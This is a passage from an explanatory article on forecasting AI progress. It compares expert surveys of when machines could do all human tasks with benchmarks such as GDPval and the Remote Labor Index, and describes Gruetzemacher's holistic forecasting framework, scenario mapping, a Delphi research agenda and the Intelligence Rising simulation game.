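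- The sample included no group recruited at a general-AI conference, while more than a quarter of the Auburn respondents came from the HLAI conference.

However, Zhang and colleagues told people to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service, which makes the target slightly easier to reach. They also defined economically relevant tasks as those in O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves, so the percentage at least referred to an existing list of tasks.

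Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 the same question again. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant in such a small group, but it gives no sign that experts were becoming more optimistic about this distant goal around the time of the Auburn survey. Forecasts for nearer milestones did move earlier. For example, the date for an AI-written bestselling novel went from 2059 to 2034 between the two surveys.

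The large shift in opinion came after 2022. Grace and colleagues used the same definition in their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task went from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047. For all occupations, the date went from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the change in sample probably didn't cause the shift. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. However, for 15 of the 18 specific tasks compared with the 2016 survey, the 2023 forecasts were later than the 2016 ones.

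The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts since 2025. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most of the experts' forecasts were for much less progress than the leaders of AI companies were predicting. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems.

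On 2 June 2026 the institute published an update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AGI by 2050. That is seven years later than the Auburn date for 90% of tasks, but it does not mean that experts have become more cautious, because the target is different. The institute's AGI must:

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation;
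- cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour;
- be commercially available, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists.

This milestone is easier than the Auburn scenario in that it leaves out physical work, but the rest of its definition makes it harder. The requirement to cover "every occupation" adds the most difficulty, since one occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the date.

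A better measure of changing opinion is a question the panel answered twice, nine months apart, about where AI will rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. People who answered both times raised their estimates modestly. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction.

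### How much of human work can AI do now?

The Auburn respondents' median estimates were 40% of human tasks for 2023 and 60% for 2028. A straight line between them gives about 54% at the end of 2026. No study has measured that share, but several have measured something similar.

The best-known estimate for 2023 comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They judged that access to a large language model would let American workers complete about 15% of their tasks much faster at the same quality. The share rose to between 47% and 56% with further software built on top of such models, though much of that software did not yet exist. Researchers call these tasks "exposed" to AI, which is a looser standard than the one in the Auburn survey. Writing a contract would count as exposed if a tool halved the time a lawyer needed, even though the lawyer would still do part of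 the work.

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025, comes closer to measuring whether AI can do the task itself. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations supplied real pieces of work, such as legal briefs and engineering drawings, and other professionals compared the AI's version with a human's without knowing which was which. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, matched or beat the human about 12% of the time. The best model at the test's launch scored 47.6%, and GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% in December 2025.

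These results suggest that 40% was too high for 2023. GPT-4o came out almost a year after the forecast's target date and was still far below 40% on desk work, where language models are strongest. The forecast can be defended only with a lower standard than GDPval's, which compared models with people who had 14 years of experience on average. Someone who took "typical human" to mean a person with no training in the task could have judged AI capable of many more tasks.

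The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025, gave a far lower figure. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects, including architectural plans, animations and video games, half of which took the freelancers more than 11 hours. The best AI agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of the projects. Each GDPval task is bounded and comes with the files, but a freelance project combines many tasks and fails if one goes badly, so an AI could do most of the tasks and still complete almost no projects. The Auburn question was about tasks, so GDPval is the closer comparison. Both sets of results predate the models of 2026 and are best read as lower limits on what AI can now do in these tests.

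A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson examined thousands of tasks from across the American economy. Models did a minimally sufficient job, without human edits, on roughly half to three quarters of the tasks they tried, all of which suited a language model. The team also found that AI's abilities had improved steadily rather than in sudden jumps, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). This gives some support to drawing a straight line between the 2023 and 2028 forecasts, though steady progress isn't necessarily linear.

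Employment figures cannot establish whether the forecasts were right, because the respondents forecast what AI could feasibly do, not what employers would adopt. Figures on AI use have the same limitation, since they count only the tasks people have chosen to give to AI.

Task weighting also makes the comparison harder. The Auburn definition counts every distinct task equally, so stocking shelves counts no more than tuning pianos. OpenAI chose the GDPval occupations largely for their contribution to wages, and the Remote Labor Index contains the projects its makers could obtain from freelancers. Neither is a sample of all distinct tasks, so a success rate on either one doesn't measure the share of human tasks that AI can do.

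These tests leave out physical work, which is part of "human tasks" and the largest gap in the evidence. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks people do on computers and 10% of the rest. If computer tasks make up half of all human tasks, AI can do 45% of the total, which is below the 54% on the respondents' line. If they make up 70%, AI can do 59%, and the respondents were too cautious.

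## What did Gruetzemacher propose besides surveys?

A few months after the preprint appeared, Gruetzemacher argued in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) that forecasts consisting only of dates are undesirable. Nobody knows how to build human-level AI, and there is no definitive test for it. Planners also can't learn from a date whether to prepare for a single broadly capable system or many separate services. It is doubtful, too, that experts can forecast reliably over long periods. Gruetzemacher cites research on forecasting tournaments as showing that even the best forecasters do no better than a coin toss on events more than five years away, although that research mostly concerned politics.

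The proposed alternative was to combine several kinds of forecast, with a survey like the Auburn one as just one source of information.

### How the framework operates

Forecasters begin by collecting three kinds of material:

- **Statistical forecasts** extend measured trends, such as investment in AI or the computation used to train it. Forecasters can also search patents and publications for fast-growing lines of research.
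- **Expert judgement** covers developments for which there is little or no past data. It comes from interviews and surveys, and optionally from prediction markets or the Delphi technique, which questions experts anonymously in several rounds and shows them a summary of the group's answers between rounds.
- **Scenarios** describe possible developments, including ones that no existing trend would suggest.

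The forecasters and a group of experts then combine this material into a map of future technologies with probable dates. Because the map covers only technology, planners add economic, political and social factors. They might write three or four broad narratives for politicians and the public, in the style the oil company Shell popularized in the 1970s, and much more detailed scenarios for internal use. Decision makers could also rehearse the scenarios in a role-playing game. None of this planning needs AI experts, whose time is hard to get.

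The map also helps forecasters choose what to ask next. They update the trends, write new questions and repeat the process, perhaps once a year.

### Drawing the map

Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, use the term "scenario mapping" for techniques that draw scenarios as a network, with arrows showing what could lead to what. These techniques have no fixed limit on the number of scenarios, whereas conventional scenario planning produces between two and eight. In one existing technique, scenario network mapping, about 20 people typically develop 30 to 50 scenarios in workshops. Another, the fuzzy cognitive map, gives every arrow a weight so that a computer can calculate how a change in one part of the map affects the rest.

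Gruetzemacher's own technique, judgmental distillation mapping, adds dates to a map of this second kind. The forecasters first break the collected material into pieces small enough for an expert to assess. They then question the experts in repeated rounds of questionnaires and interviews. An expert might judge whether an extended trend is reasonable and respond to other experts' objections. The experts also judge which technologies would make others possible. The forecasters distil these answers into a map that would typically contain six to twenty technologies.

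Forecasters directly forecast only the technologies at the start of the map, because these are close enough for ordinary methods. For each one, they produce a curve giving the probability that it will have arrived by each year. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a date at random from each curve, follows the arrows to work out when the later technologies would arrive, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the forecast for the later technologies.

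Here is an invented example with four technologies. The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Technology | What it needs | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands | Direct forecast | 50% |
| Robots that learn a chore from a few demonstrations | Direct forecast | 60% |
| Simulator good enough to train robots with simple grippers | Direct forecast | 20% |
| Robot that does most household chores | Either the first two together, or the simulator | 44% |

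If the three direct forecasts are independent, the chance of getting both the hands and the learning is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The chance that this route and the simulator both fail is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so the chance of a household robot is 44%. A survey could also have produced the 44%, but the map shows how to revise it. If dexterous hands became available, for example, the chance would rise to 68%.

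The example also shows a weakness in the technique. Technologies often advance together because they depend on the same money or computers. Suppose the learning always arrives within the ten years if the hands do. The chance of having both is then 50% instead of 30%, and the chance of the household robot rises from 44% to 60%, even though the direct forecasts haven't changed. Anyone using the technique would have to ask experts how the technologies depend on one another as well as when each will arrive. The framework paper gives no formula for combining the arrows, but it links to the code for its own example, a map whose input dates Gruetzemacher assigned at random.

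### From a failed roadmap to a dissertation

The case for mapping rested partly on a failed attempt in 2009, when thirteen researchers working on human-level AI met to agree on a roadmap to it. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the researchers tended to favour roadmaps that matched their own work, and the organisers struggled to get agreement on much at all. The workshop produced seven loosely connected milestones, ranging from learning to play video games in general to an "employment test" of whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid for. The organisers concluded that human-level AI was like a mountain with many routes to the top, and that the easiest route is hard to identify from below.

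Gruetzemacher and Paradice call this failure the best evidence for using the new techniques, but it is weak evidence. A network can record several routes at once, so the participants would not have had to agree on one. That does not make the network's dates accurate, though, and the 2019 paper proposes the techniques but reports no trial of them.

Gruetzemacher tried out the proposal in a 2020 dissertation, which combined the survey with interviews, the Delphi technique and bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications). It also developed and demonstrated two new scenario mapping methods. Two of the demonstrated techniques produced forecasts, and according to the abstract, interviews and other questioning of leading specialists yielded "significant insights regarding future progress in AI". Gruetzemacher presents the dissertation as the first known demonstration of a holistic forecasting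 framework in any field. It shows that people can carry out the procedure, but finding out whether the procedure forecasts better than a survey takes years, because the predicted dates have to pass.

### What a panel of forecasting experts wanted

The Delphi part of this work was meant to find out what AI forecasting researchers should study. For *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues invited 32 people, most with experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part. They first answered four open questions, including which questions and methods researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged the answers into lists and sent the lists back for comment. Twelve participants then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

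These were among the items with the highest scores for importance:

| Item | Importance | Feasibility | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Questions* | | | |
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 8 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and effective | 4.26 | 3.54 | 7 |
| How to identify the most plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 | 9 |
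| *Methods* | | | |
| Hybrids of statistics and judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear and effective forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Combining results into metrics for comparison with humans | 4.20 | 3.60 | 5 |
| In-depth analysis of specific questions | 4.19 | 4.17 | 8 |

The scores give the framework some support, since the panel rated hybrid methods above every other kind. The panel also thought it important to identify paths to transformative AI, which is the purpose of the maps, but rated this well below average for feasibility. It gave an importance score of 4.12 to the question of how to forecast the automation of different human tasks, the subject of the Auburn survey, and only 3.68 to the implications of AI timelines. The average for all questions was 3.83.

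With so few raters, the order of the items means little. The top question's mean score of 4.62 has a standard error of about 0.26, so a different eight experts could easily have put another question first. Only two people rated some of the methods. For "statistical forecasting techniques", the published mean and standard deviation for feasibility imply that one gave the lowest possible score and the other the highest. Rating was the last step, so the experts couldn't revise their scores after seeing the group's, as participants in a forecasting Delphi usually can. Every item came from the panel's own suggestions, so Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues warn against taking a low score to mean that a question is unimportant.

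The agenda, published in a journal in 2021, suggests that surveys are probably more useful for short- and medium-term forecasts than for long-term timelines that people could act on. It describes separate timelines for many plausible scenarios as desirable but likely too difficult to produce.

### Is the combination better than its parts?

*A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* cites evidence that points towards a simpler approach than its own. Studies of past technology forecasts found that statistical methods were more accurate than the alternatives, and that forecasts about computers and autonomous systems were the most accurate. If these findings hold, adding expert opinion to a good trend might make the forecast worse.

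Gruetzemacher argues that statistical methods perform poorly where there is little past data or the event has no precedent, and that transformative AI is such a case. The framework therefore keeps the trends but lets experts adjust them. Gruetzemacher also quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who wrote in 2017 that "simply extrapolating past trends will be misleading". This argument is reasonable for technologies at the far end of a map, but less convincing for those at the start, which are there because ordinary methods can forecast them. Trends might predict those technologies better without expert adjustment.

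Experts can overlook a problem with a trend, as the Auburn respondents did with the cost of computing power. Judgmental distillation mapping would also show experts a trend, but an interviewer could then ask about the economics behind it, and other experts could object. One person who had done the arithmetic might have corrected the rest. This is an advantage over a questionnaire if somebody in the group notices the problem.

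The technique also gives its facilitators a lot of power, since they decide how to break up the material, which experts see which parts, and how to merge the answers into one map. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this leaves them ample room for judgement, and that the process takes enough resources to suit a team better than a single forecaster. Two teams could interview the same experts and draw different maps, so comparing two teams' maps would be a useful check.

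As a different check, Gruetzemacher proposed a pilot that included events one to three years away, so that the first results would come in quickly. No one seems to have published results from such a pilot, and no other group appears to have used judgmental distillation mapping to forecast AI. The most similar method is probably the one Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone described in 2021, which also has experts draw a network of causes. It is meant to find milestones that would give early warning of transformative progress, so it can be useful without predicting dates.

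### Simulation games

Gruetzemacher has since developed the framework's role-playing game further than its other parts. After Auburn, Gruetzemacher became an assistant professor at Wichita State University and executive director of the Transformative Futures Institute, according to a profile from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Gruetzemacher also helped create a game called Intelligence Rising. It typically has four teams, which play governments such as those of China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A game takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts at a shorter version had failed. The game can also be played online, but its creators find the in-person games more instructive.

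*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could suddenly change a game's course.

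Such games explore what people might do if AI advanced quickly, which the Auburn survey did not cover, but they do not estimate how likely such an advance is or how soon it might come. The 2020 Delphi panel rated simulation and role-playing games at 2.91 for importance, the second-lowest score among 29 forecasting methods, though it considered them highly feasible. The panel was rating their value for forecasting, whereas their role in the framework was training and planning.

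The findings also depend on what the facilitators observed, and facilitators have their own biases. A pattern that recurs across 43 games could reflect how governments and companies would behave, but it could also come from the rules, the kinds of people who choose to play, or what the facilitators expected to see.
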